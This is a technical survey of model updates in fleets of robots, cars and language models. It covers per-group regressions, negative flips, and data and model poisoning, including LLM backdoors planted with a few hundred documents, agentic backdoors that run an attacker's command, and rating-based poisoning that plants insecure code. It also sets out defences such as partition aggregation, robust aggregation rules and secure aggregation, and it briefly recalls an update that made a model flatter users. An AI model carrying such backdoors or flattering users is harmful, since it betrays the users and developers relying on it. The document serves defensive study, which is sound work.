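Ordinary users rated answers honestly, and training on those ratings contributed to the error without any user intending it. Deliberately manipulating the ratings would have been a form of poisoning. OpenAI did not publish experiments that separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so how much the ratings contributed is uncertain.

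### A better average and a worse minority

Suppose 100 units each make 1,000 decisions, and the old model gets 2% wrong on every unit. A new version cuts the error rate to 1% for 90 units but raises it to 5% for the other ten, which work in unusual surroundings.

| Group | Units | Old error rate | New error rate | Old errors | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90 | 2% | 1% | 1,800 | 900 |
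| Minority | 10 | 2% | 5% | 200 | 500 |
| Fleet | 100 | 2% | 1.4% | 2,000 | 1,400 |

The fleet makes 30% fewer errors overall, but the minority makes two and a half times as many. A release test based on the average would approve this version, and would do so for any minority error rate below 11%. Smaller groups have even less influence on the average. If 40 of the 4,000 cars worked in one unusual town and got every decision wrong, an improvement from 2% to 1% elsewhere would still bring the fleet average down to 1.99%.

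Training can produce this result because it usually minimises the average loss over all examples, most of which come from the majority. The weighted average in federated learning has the same effect.

Training one model on several tasks together can improve its performance on some and worsen it on others. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, trained models for real robot arms and scored them from 0 to 100 on each task. A model that learned five single-arm tasks together scored 92 on one of them, compared with 52 for a model trained on that task alone. On another task, it scored 33.3, compared with 100 for a model trained only on that task. The experiment compared different tasks for the same robots, not different sites in a fleet, so it is only indirect evidence of how shared training affects a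 minority of users.

Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, compared two versions of a program that looks for tuberculosis, using X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City. The overall AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.78. Among men it rose from 0.73 to 0.76, but the improvement did not extend to women, whose AUC went from 0.80 to 0.79, a difference well within chance.

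A developer can guard against such harm by measuring each group's error rate separately and rejecting any release that makes one much worse. To do this, it must know which groups to compare and have enough data from each. With 100 decisions, a rise from 2% to 5% means about three extra errors, which could easily be chance, while with 1,000 it means about 30. If the developer can identify the ten units in the example, it can leave them on the old version, which brings the fleet's error rate down to 1.1% instead of 1.4%, but it must then maintain and test two models.

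### New versions that fail old cases

Regression occurs when a new version fails on a case that the old one handled. Researchers call each such case a negative flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong:

negative flip rate = P(new wrong | old right)

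Suppose the old version passes 9,000 of 10,000 tests and the new one passes 9,200. The new version may have repaired 500 cases and broken 300, a negative flip rate of 3.3%, but the totals show only a gain of 200.

This happens because training on new examples adjusts parameters that many behaviours share, and nothing in those examples preserves the old behaviours. In severe cases, known as catastrophic forgetting, a model loses whole skills. In their survey of robot models, Li and colleagues use the term "safety drift" for updates that weaken previously safe behaviour. They consider exhaustive regression testing impractical because the range of possible inputs is too large.

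A newer version of a commercial breast-screening program detected cancer better overall but gave some cancers a lower risk score. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of Transpara on 117,709 past examinations from Norway. For cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the AUC rose from 0.949 to 0.976. The new version gave its highest risk score to 689 of these 737 cancers, up from 642. However, 11 cancers that had received the highest score from the old version did not receive it from the new one, including three that both radiologists had rated as suspicious.

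The study also included 200 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screenings. The new version gave a lower score to 24 of the 90 that had received the highest score from the old version. It also raised 23 others to the highest score, so the total changed only from 90 to 89. Because the study was retrospective, no patient's care depended on these scores.

An update can also make a model's existing settings unsuitable. In the tuberculosis study, Codlin and colleagues first kept the old version's score threshold. The new version generally gave higher scores, so the share of people without tuberculosis whom it correctly cleared fell from 45.8% to 23.1%. A clinic would have ordered 36.4% more laboratory tests to find 6.7% more cases. A new threshold restored roughly the old performance, but a clinic would have to know that the threshold needed changing.

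In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) retrained two driving planners, the models that choose a car's path, on seven groups of recorded scenes in turn. They did this 24 times with different methods, orders and random seeds, then tested each final version in simulation. None was measurably better than the version it would have replaced. The weaker planner, PlanTF, had passed 32 of 56 test scenarios before the updates. Over its 12 runs, 146 passes turned into failures, a negative flip rate of 38%, and only 56 failures turned into passes.

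Open-loop testing, a simpler method, would have approved some of these updates. It measures how far a planned path lies from the recorded one, without letting the planner's mistakes affect what happens next. By that measure, half of the PlanTF runs improved on the original, although all 12 drove worse in simulation. The updates used recorded logs rather than data from a working fleet, and tests on 56 scenarios could have missed modest gains. But on a larger set of 630 scenarios, all eight final versions that were retested still scored below the originals.

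The most effective countermeasure in these experiments is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. When Zhu and colleagues trained one model on the five single-arm tasks in sequence, its average score was 31.4, compared with 86.9 for models trained on each task separately. With replay, it reached 97.2. Keeping 2% of the old demonstrations was enough to prevent forgetting on average. Karli and Fitzgerald also found that demonstrations from uncertain moments helped only when mixed with other data. Training on those demonstrations alone cut the robot's success rate to 28.4%, less than half its previous level.

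Replay did not rescue PlanTF, but it prevented a large drop in the other planner's driving score. Without replay, one training method lowered that score from 0.823 to 0.318, mostly because of the last group of scenes. With replay, the score finished at 0.828. When the same group came earlier, the score fell by a similar amount, but later updates reversed most of the drop. A developer who tested only the final version could therefore have missed a dangerous intermediate version.

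Developers can also restrict flips directly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes methods that cap the negative flip rate during training, train the new model to imitate the old one, or keep the old model's predictions and choose between those and the new model's. Any such cap has to allow for chance, since two runs of the same method in the PlanTF experiments that differed only in random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios.

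Choosing between an old and a new model is difficult without knowing the right answer. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old language model. Of the three updates they examined closely, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. The old model corrected some of the new one's errors but also made mistakes on requests that the new model would have answered correctly.

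## Poisoned data from a few units in a central pool

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data or model changes in order to alter the trained model. With central pooling, the developer runs the training but cannot vouch for everything in the pool, so an attacker only has to get the right data into it. (Federated learning adds another route, through the model changes that units send.)

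### Who can write to the pool

| Contributor | What they can change | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of a unit | Its sensors, its software and everything it records | Usually has only a few units |
| User | Ratings, complaints, and which suggestions to accept | Cannot write the model's answers |
| Bystander | The scene in front of the cars | Does not control the labels or the selection of recordings |
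| Intruder | Data on a hacked unit, in transit or on a server | Has to break the security first |
| Supplier | Purchased data, labels or a ready-made base model | Depends on the developer's choice of supplier |

A robotaxi company usually owns its cars, so the first row matters more for fleets of private cars, home robots or medical devices. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists intercepting data during collection as one way to poison it. Suppliers matter most for robots because, as Li and colleagues point out, developers often fine-tune robot models on demonstrations from varied, possibly unvetted sources.

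Language models learn from public web text, so almost anyone can add to their training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker could poison that data by posting on public discussion pages on other people's websites. It also gives a way to estimate how much of this text survives web crawling and data cleaning, since text the developer discards does no harm.

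The crudest aim of poisoning is general degradation, which makes the model worse at everything. A targeted error affects only chosen inputs, such as one type of road sign. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

Ordinary tests should reveal general degradation, but they will miss a backdoor unless they include the trigger. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, compared backdoored language models with clean ones on standard benchmarks. The largest backdoored model averaged 58.5%, against 58.3% for its clean counterpart.

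### Share or number

How much poisoned data an attack needs depends on its aim. For general degradation, the share of the pool matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of language models with and without corrupted text and compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share, ε:

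Δ ≈ C × ε^a

The exponent a varied with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues proved that it would generally be 2 if the training objective responded smoothly to poisoning, in which case cutting the poisoned share of the data to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, but any positive exponent means that a fixed amount of poisoned data does less damage in a larger pool.

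Backdoors behave differently. The main evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), published by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more training text, up to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

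One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to compromise any model, but 250 were enough for every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on the share of poisoned text, the largest model would have needed over 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

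The study has important limits. Its main experiment trained models to produce gibberish, a harmless behaviour chosen partly because it can be measured without further training. The researchers did not test whether these backdoors would survive the safety training given to commercial models. In a smaller experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a different backdoor. Anthropic cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argued that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any data into the training set, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

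One intuitive explanation for the result is that clean examples rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to remove its effect. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) derives a mathematical mechanism for a single artificial neuron. As the poisoned share π falls, the attacker can compensate with a stronger trigger. The strength required grows as π^(−1/2) if the neuron cannot learn new features, but only as π^(−1/4) if it can. If the pool grows 16-fold while the poisoned samples stay the same, the trigger must be four times as strong in the first case but only twice as strong in the second. Real networks are far more complicated, so this is at most part of the explanation.

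### Later results on language models

Later work supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but shows that the number needed depends heavily on the behaviour being planted. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a software agent 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data to plant a harmful action. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data. Success became common from about 1,000.

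Hu and colleagues poisoned only the initial training data to plant a harder behaviour, running an attacker's command on the user's computer. They then trained the models as agents on clean data. When 0.1% of the initial data was poisoned, the backdoor in the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, survived all the later training stages. With the more effective of two triggers, the model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts.

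But 0.1% of that training set was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the backdoor with the less effective trigger barely worked. The command appeared on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% for the same trigger at the full 0.1%. Each percentage comes from a single training run.

Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment. With the same amount of data, the more effective trigger's success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect frontier commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they have not tested any.

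Clean data can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes poisoned examples that had little or no effect on their own but created a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same kind. This may be because a model trained only on poisoned data associates the bad behaviour with the whole task, while clean examples teach it to associate the behaviour with the trigger. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. Pallakonda and colleagues saw a related effect. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models almost never misbehaved without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority.

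### What this means for a growing fleet

Suppose the developer of the invented fleet selects ten short recordings, or clips, per car per day for training, so the 4,000 cars contribute 1.2 million clips in 30 days. Suppose a backdoor needs 250 clips, which a single car could supply in 25 days. If the fleet grows to 20,000 cars, the monthly pool rises to 6 million clips and the attacker's share falls from 0.02% to 0.004%. If the backdoor still needs 250 clips, the extra 4.8 million clips provide no protection.

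A larger fleet also has more potential attackers. If each car independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being under hostile control, a fleet of 4,000 cars has a 33% chance of containing at least one such car, and a fleet of 20,000 has an 86% chance.

The figure of 250 comes from text documents averaging 1,680 tokens each, and nobody has established an equivalent for driving, so it does not show that 250 clips would be enough to compromise a driving model. An attacker who writes a document controls both the trigger and the response the model learns, whereas a bystander who puts a sticker on a sign controls only the image, and the developer's software supplies the label. The clip also has to pass the selection step, which discards most recordings. An owner who can falsify a car's recorded movements has more influence, but only to the extent that the developer trains on those movements.

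### Poisoning through user feedback

OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed that honest votes from users can contribute to a bad result. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of dishonest votes. The simulated attacker could only write prompts and rate the answers, as any user can. The researchers mixed this feedback with ordinary feedback and trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the mixture.

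With 200 bad ratings among 2,000, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 51% to 65% of multiple-choice trials, depending on the version of the attack, up from 5% before the attack. In another test, which used false financial news, mixing 100 bad ratings with 10,000 clean ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false answer from 34% to 73%. General test scores barely changed. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of bad examples.

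The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers rather than choose from a list. For invented facts and false news, the model went back to its original answers in tests with up to 2,000 bad ratings among 5,000. In a preliminary test with 5,000 bad ratings among 10,000, 16% of its answers were poisoned. Multiple-choice results therefore overstate the risk of planting new facts.

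Insecure code was an exception. After 200 bad ratings among 2,000, the model wrote a known security flaw into 60% of its answers to open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a model's existing behavior is easier than teaching it a new one. The result is a concern for developers who train coding assistants on the suggestions users accept, although commercial systems may have safeguards the experiment lacked.

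The choice of training method probably matters too. With a second common method, the reported effect in the multiple-choice test about invented facts was only 11%. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that preference ratings affect a trained model less directly and less predictably than numerical rewards do. This hinders attackers, but also developers trying to work out how much damage a batch of bad ratings has done.

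### Robot and driving models

The clearest physical experiment used a small robot arm that picks up a Lego brick and places it on a black square. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) trained the arm's model on 320 clean demonstrations plus either one or three poisoned ones. With three poisoned demonstrations, the arm locked into a fixed position and never completed the task when the instruction contained a trigger word. Without the trigger word, it succeeded about half the time, as it had before the poisoning.

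One poisoned demonstration reduced the success rate with the trigger word to 6.7%. But the unpoisoned model's success rate already dropped to 27.8% when the unfamiliar word appeared, so the poisoning accounts for only about 21 percentage points of the drop from 50%. The study covered one task and one robot, and Bühler and Schutera leave open whether so few demonstrations would be enough in a larger dataset. Three demonstrations were about 1% of the training set, and the same share of a community collection with 22,900 demonstrations would be about 230.

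Making a robot perform a chosen wrong action is harder than making it stop. *AttackVLA* (2025) planted backdoors that made a physical arm do a different task, such as putting food in a bin. The backdoors succeeded 50% of the time on average, and the robot completed 60% of its normal tasks. Both figures were lower than in simulation.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, report that their attack succeeded 86.4% of the time in simulation with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, while the robot still completed 95.2% of its normal tasks. Their attacker also controlled how the model was trained. A dishonest supplier of a ready-made model could have that control, but a car owner who can only add data to the pool would not.

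Evidence about driving is more limited. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) studied graffiti as a trigger in a model that answers questions about road scenes, and measured success by the text of the answers. A wrong answer might lead to a wrong manoeuvre in a car that relied on it, but the experiment did not involve driving.

### Tracing and limiting contributions

A signed record of origin shows which unit a recording came from. Each car holds a secret cryptographic key and uses it to sign every clip, along with the time, the place and the software version. The developer can then detect a clip that someone altered in transit or submitted under a false identity. However, a valid signature does not rule out tampering before the clip was signed. A car will sign its recording of a doctored road sign as usual, and an intruder who controls the car may be able to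 sign false data.

If the origin of each clip is reliably known, each unit's contribution can be capped. With a cap of 50 clips per car per month, an attacker who needs 250 clips in a month has to control at least five cars. The cap should be an absolute number rather than a percentage of the pool, because a limit of 0.1% would let one car contribute 1,200 of the 1.2 million monthly clips, and that allowance would grow with the fleet.

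A cap of 50 clips per car would shrink the monthly pool to at most 200,000 clips and could discard useful data from cars that work in unusual places. Caps work better for cars than for software, because a second car costs far more than a second account. A bystander can get around a per-car cap by altering a sign that hundreds of cars pass, so the developer also needs a cap per location.

### Filtering and retraining

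Filters look for differences between poisoned and clean examples. For instance, models often learn poisoned examples more easily, which gives these examples a low loss (training error). But *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that some clean examples have an equally low loss, so no fixed threshold separates the two groups exactly. Its method deliberately trains a strongly backdoored model to identify suspect examples, removes them and trains a new model on the rest. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) instead looks for a clean subset that covers enough of the useful information, without trying to keep every clean example.

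When poisoned data is rare, an imperfect filter can flag far more clean clips than poisoned ones. Suppose a filter catches 90% of poisoned clips and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. From a pool of 1.2 million clips with 250 poisoned ones, it would flag 225 poisoned clips and about 12,000 clean ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged clips would be poisoned, and some of the clean ones would probably show the rare hazards that the developer most needs. An attacker who could submit 2,500 poisoned clips would still get 250 through. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch almost every poisoned document.

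If the developer discovers poisoning after training, the safest remedy is to retrain without the suspect data. Further training on clean data may not be enough, because the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted survived several stages of it. Retraining should also start from a version that predates the poisoning, so the developer needs a record of the data used to train each version.

Distillation further complicates the removal of poisoned data. *Homeopathic Learning* builds on experiments in which a teacher model passed a trait to its student through training data that seemed unrelated to the trait. A developer who trains small models to copy large ones, as Waymo does, may therefore have to replace the teacher and its outputs as well as the original clips.

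### The partition guarantee

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, proved that finding exactly how many wrong labels a decision can withstand is NP-complete even for simple linear classifiers, so no known method is fast on every large dataset. They compute upper and lower bounds on that number instead.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020; conference version 2021) limits the effect of poisoned data by changing how the model is built. It divides the training data into separate groups, trains one model on each, and has the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a group regardless of what else is in the pool, so a bad example can affect only one model.

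A fleet developer could apply the rule to units, so that all of a car's data goes to one of 50 models. Suppose that 38 models classify an object as a cyclist and 12 as a sign. If an attacker corrupts the data of any 12 models, the worst outcome is that 12 votes move from "cyclist" to "sign". The vote is then 26 to 24, and the result stands. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the number of corrupted models that the result can withstand is

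⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. For 38 to 12, this gives 12 or 13. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker puts in the data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors, assuming that the trigger has no effect without poisoned training data.

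The method loses accuracy because each model trains on only a fraction of the data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for three image tasks. The last column shows how many training examples can be added or removed with the method still guaranteed to classify half of the test images correctly.

| Task | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Examples withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
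| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

With too many models, each becomes so weak that the guarantee shrinks as well. In the invented fleet, each of 50 models would learn from 80 cars that together drive 12,000 miles a day. A hazard that occurs once per 100,000 miles would appear in each model's data only about once every eight days.

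Training need not take much more computation, because each model trains on a fiftieth of the data. For CIFAR-10, each of the 50 models took about a minute and a half to train on one graphics processor. But every decision requires running all 50 models, which would be difficult on a car. A vote among fixed options also does not directly suit a planner that chooses a continuous path. The method may be more practical for labelling images in a data centre.

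The guarantee also depends on keeping the models separate. If all 50 start from the same purchased base model or use the same automatic labels, one corrupted supplier can affect every vote. If cars from 30 groups pass the same doctored sign, it can affect 30 models. The guarantee covers only whether poisoning can change the result, which may be wrong even without poisoning.

Levine and Feizi got much better results when they assumed that an attacker could change only labels. Every model can then learn general visual features from all the images and use labels only from its own group. With 50 models, the vote was 97.1% accurate on traffic signs and withstood 25 changed labels. With 400, it was 95.8% accurate and withstood 176. This assumption could fit a developer that trusts its cameras but buys labels from outside.

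A later method, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), strengthens the general guarantee by using each example to train several models, according to a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproven conjecture is true, both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible protection when they use the most data-efficient learner. Large gains would then have to come from models that can learn the task from fewer examples.

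## Poisoning and its defences in federated learning

Federated learning keeps the training data on the units, so the data cannot be filtered centrally. An attacker can tamper with the data a unit trains on (data poisoning), which indirectly corrupts the model update the unit sends, or take over the unit's software and alter the update directly (model poisoning). A bystander who doctors a road sign can carry out only data poisoning.

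Researchers call a unit Byzantine if it may send anything at all, whether because of an attack, a software bug or broken hardware. Defences against Byzantine units therefore also help with malfunctions.

### Why a plain average fails

Suppose 100 units each send a change to one parameter. Ninety-nine send +0.1 and one sends −20. The average is (9.9 − 20) / 100 = −0.101, so a single unit has reversed the sign of the average. The median is still 0.1. If the server first clips every change to at most 0.2 in size, the bad unit's change becomes −0.2 and the average is 0.097.

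Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that every weighted average has this weakness. If unit i sends the update Vᵢ and has weight λᵢ, the last of n units can make the result equal any target U by sending

Vₙ = (U − Σ λᵢVᵢ) / λₙ

where the sum covers the other units. To make the average −1 in the example, the bad unit would send −109.9. Hitting a target exactly requires knowledge of the other updates, but a unit without that knowledge can still push the average as far as it likes. Federated averaging has a further weakness, because each unit reports its own number of examples and so influences its own weight.

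### Rules that limit a bad unit

Several aggregation rules replace the plain average. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter. The trimmed mean drops the highest fraction β and the lowest fraction β of the values, then averages the rest. In the example, a trimmed mean with β = 1% drops the −20 and one of the 0.1s, so the result is 0.1.

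Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates. With n units, of which up to f may be bad, it gives each update a score:

score(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates closest to Vᵢ

The server then uses the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest. Suppose five units send 0.07, 0.10, 0.11, 0.13 and −20, and f is 1. Each score covers the two nearest neighbours. The value 0.11 scores 0.0005, the lowest of the five, while −20 scores about 807. The score must count only near neighbours. If it covered all the updates, some bad units could send extreme values to drag the centre of the group away, and another could send that false centre and have it chosen.

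| Rule | Bad units tolerated | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate median | Less than half, minus a margin for sampling noise | Honest units draw their data from the same distribution, and their updates have limited variance and skewness |
| Trimmed mean | Up to the share β, which must be below half | Same distribution, very few extreme honest values, and a known upper limit on the share of bad units |
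| Krum | f units, where 2f + 2 < n | Same distribution, a known limit f, and honest updates that lie close to the true gradient |
| Norm clipping | No fixed share, but each bad unit can add at most τ/n to the average | Harmful updates have to be large |

Norm clipping shrinks any update longer than a threshold τ and then averages the updates. For 100 units, Krum's condition allows up to 48 bad ones, but Krum also has a demanding requirement that honest updates lie close to the true gradient, the direction that would reduce the error fastest. With ten bad units out of 100, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient to be less than about a twentieth of the gradient's length. Units can get closer by averaging over more examples, but the gradient shrinks as training nears its end, and the permitted distance shrinks with it.

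Yin and colleagues also worked out how much error remains. With n units that each hold r examples, and a share α of bad units, the error of the trimmed mean grows roughly as

α/√r + 1/√(rn)

They proved that no rule can improve on this rate in general. Adding units shrinks only the second term. If a fleet grows from 4,000 to 20,000 cars and 1% of them are still bad, the damage from the bad cars stays the same.

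In a test with handwritten digits, Yin and colleagues put wrong labels on the data of two of 40 units. The accuracy of a simple model trained with the plain average fell from 88.0% to 76.8%. Accuracy was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. The two bad units sent values of moderate size, so a check for extreme values would not have caught them.

### Honest units that differ from one another

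The guarantees for the median, the trimmed mean and Krum assume that honest units have similar data, but a fleet's units often do not. Suppose 100 of the 4,000 cars in the invented fleet drive in snow, and their data would raise some parameter by 1.0, while the other 3,900 cars leave it unchanged. The average change is 0.025, so the model learns a little about snow in each round, but the median change stays at zero however long training lasts.

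Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured this effect with 20 units and no attacker. They made some digits much rarer than others and divided the data unevenly among the units. The plain average reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. The models trained with Krum and the median had learned only the few most common digits. When the units had similar data, accuracy was above 97% with every rule.

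An attacker can exploit the differences between units without sending anything unusual. In another test by Karimireddy and colleagues, five of 25 units copied the update of one honest unit. On uneven data, accuracy was 92.7% with the plain average, which has no defence against poisoning, compared with 64.3% with the median and 37.3% with Krum.

The accuracy lost varies greatly from rule to rule. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, compared rules on CIFAR-10 images divided unevenly among 1,000 units. The plain average, the trimmed mean and norm clipping all reached 86.6% accuracy. The median reached 84.2%, and Krum only 46.9%. Multi-Krum, which averages several low-scoring updates instead of using just one, reached 86.2%. Practitioners have long preferred it to Krum, although no one had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026)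 did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

No rule can remove the problem completely. If 100 cars send updates unlike the rest, they may be under attack or they may be the only cars in snow, and the numbers can look identical in both cases. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, turned this ambiguity into a theorem. They describe the differences between honest units with two quantities. G measures the disagreement that remains even when the model suits the fleet as a whole, and B measures how quickly disagreement grows as the model moves away from that point. A training method can then guarantee a bounded error only if

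f/n < 1 / (2 + B²)

When B is zero, the limit is the familiar one half. It falls to a third when B is 1 and to a sixth when B is 2. Even below the limit, some error is unavoidable, and its lower bound is proportional to

G² × f / (n − (2 + B²)f)

For 100 units with B = 2, increasing the number of bad units from ten to sixteen raises the fraction from 0.25 to 4, and so raises the minimum error sixteenfold.

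Karimireddy and colleagues' partial remedy, bucketing, averages the updates in small random groups before applying a robust rule. Groups of two halve the variance between honest contributions, but they can also double the share of bad ones, because one bad unit corrupts its whole group's average. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares every update with those from a few units known to be honest, which helps the server keep unusual but honest updates. A car developer could use its own test cars as the known honest units, but they would be a poor reference for cars that drive in snow unless they drove in snow too.

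### Secure aggregation hides individual updates

All of these rules require the server to read each unit's update, which can reveal private data. Secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of the updates.

In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) did this with random masks that cancel out. Each pair of units agrees on a secret random number, which one unit adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose units A, B and C hold 5, 8 and 2, and arithmetic wraps around at 100. A and B agree on 30, A and C on 14, and B and C on 51.

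| Unit | Private value | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +30, +14 | 49 |
| B | 8 | −30, +51 | 29 |
| C | 2 | −14, −51 | 37 |
| Sum | 15 | 0 | 115, which wraps to 15 |

Each number the server receives looks random, but the total is correct. If a unit loses its connection after agreeing on masks, the masks no longer cancel. The units therefore give one another encrypted pieces of their secrets, so that the remaining units can help the server rebuild a missing unit's masks. A second mask protects a unit whose update arrives after the server has counted it as missing. The protocol works even if a third of the units drop out.

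This version assumed that every unit follows the protocol. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), a later version protects the privacy of honest devices even when an attacker controls up to a third of the devices and can watch everything on the server. However, a malicious device can still add −20 to the sum.

With secure aggregation, the server has no access to individual updates, so it cannot take their median, compute Krum's distances or clip them. It can instruct units to clip their own updates, but a hostile unit can ignore the instruction. If the new model behaves strangely, engineers cannot find out which unit was responsible.

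*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's production design, explains that the protocol's computational demands limit each secure sum to hundreds of users. A large system therefore sums its users in groups and combines the group sums without encryption, so a server could inspect those sums and take their median. This protects against far fewer bad units than a median of individual updates. If the invented fleet forms 40 groups of 100 cars, 20 bad cars in different groups can corrupt half of the groups, so the median's limit would fall from nearly 2,000 bad cars to 19.

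The conflict matters most when the developer does not own the units. A robotaxi company that already stores its cars' recordings has less reason to hide the updates from itself and can choose to inspect them instead.

### Proofs that a contribution is bounded

Cryptography can restore one of the lost checks. Each unit sends a commitment, which fixes its update without revealing it, and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the server that the update lies within a limit and reveals nothing else about it. The server rejects any contribution without a valid proof, so, as with clipping, no accepted update can exceed the limit.

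These proofs require a lot of computation and data. In *RoFL* (2021), the server took 19 to 20 seconds to check and add each unit's update of 262,000 parameters. Proving a limit on the update's overall length raised the data each unit sent to 75 megabytes, 72 times the size of an unprotected update. Server time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model with 26 million parameters would need about half an hour per unit. Later designs try to reduce this load. *Armadillo* (2025) combines limits on an update's overall length and on its individual entries. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) combines the range proofs for all the parameters into one short proof, although each unit still has to send a commitment for each parameter.

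A valid proof does not show that a unit trained on real data, or trained at all. It also cannot show that an update moves the model in a good direction. In the example with 100 units and a limit of 0.2, one bad unit can add 0.002 to a parameter in each round. If honest updates do not change that parameter, it will have moved by 1.0 after 500 rounds. This gradual change is a particular concern with backdoors, which honest training may do little to reverse. *MARS* (2025) notes that defences based on update size assume that backdoor updates are much larger than honest ones.

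A size limit also does not stop one attacker from contributing many times under different names. The developer can register each unit and check its identity, but this reveals which units take part in each round. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* points to group signatures, some of which let the server recognise when two submissions come from the same member without learning which member it is.

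### The dispute over practical risk

Many early papers assumed that attackers controlled a large share of the units. Shejwalkar and colleagues noted that the leading attacks assumed up to 25% and some defences up to 50%. For Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which had about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. The researchers considered much smaller shares realistic and tested what those could do to a plain average of the units' updates, on datasets including FEMNIST (handwritten characters) and Purchase (shopping records).

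| Task | Accuracy without attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of units | Model poisoning by 0.01% of units |
|---|---|---|---|
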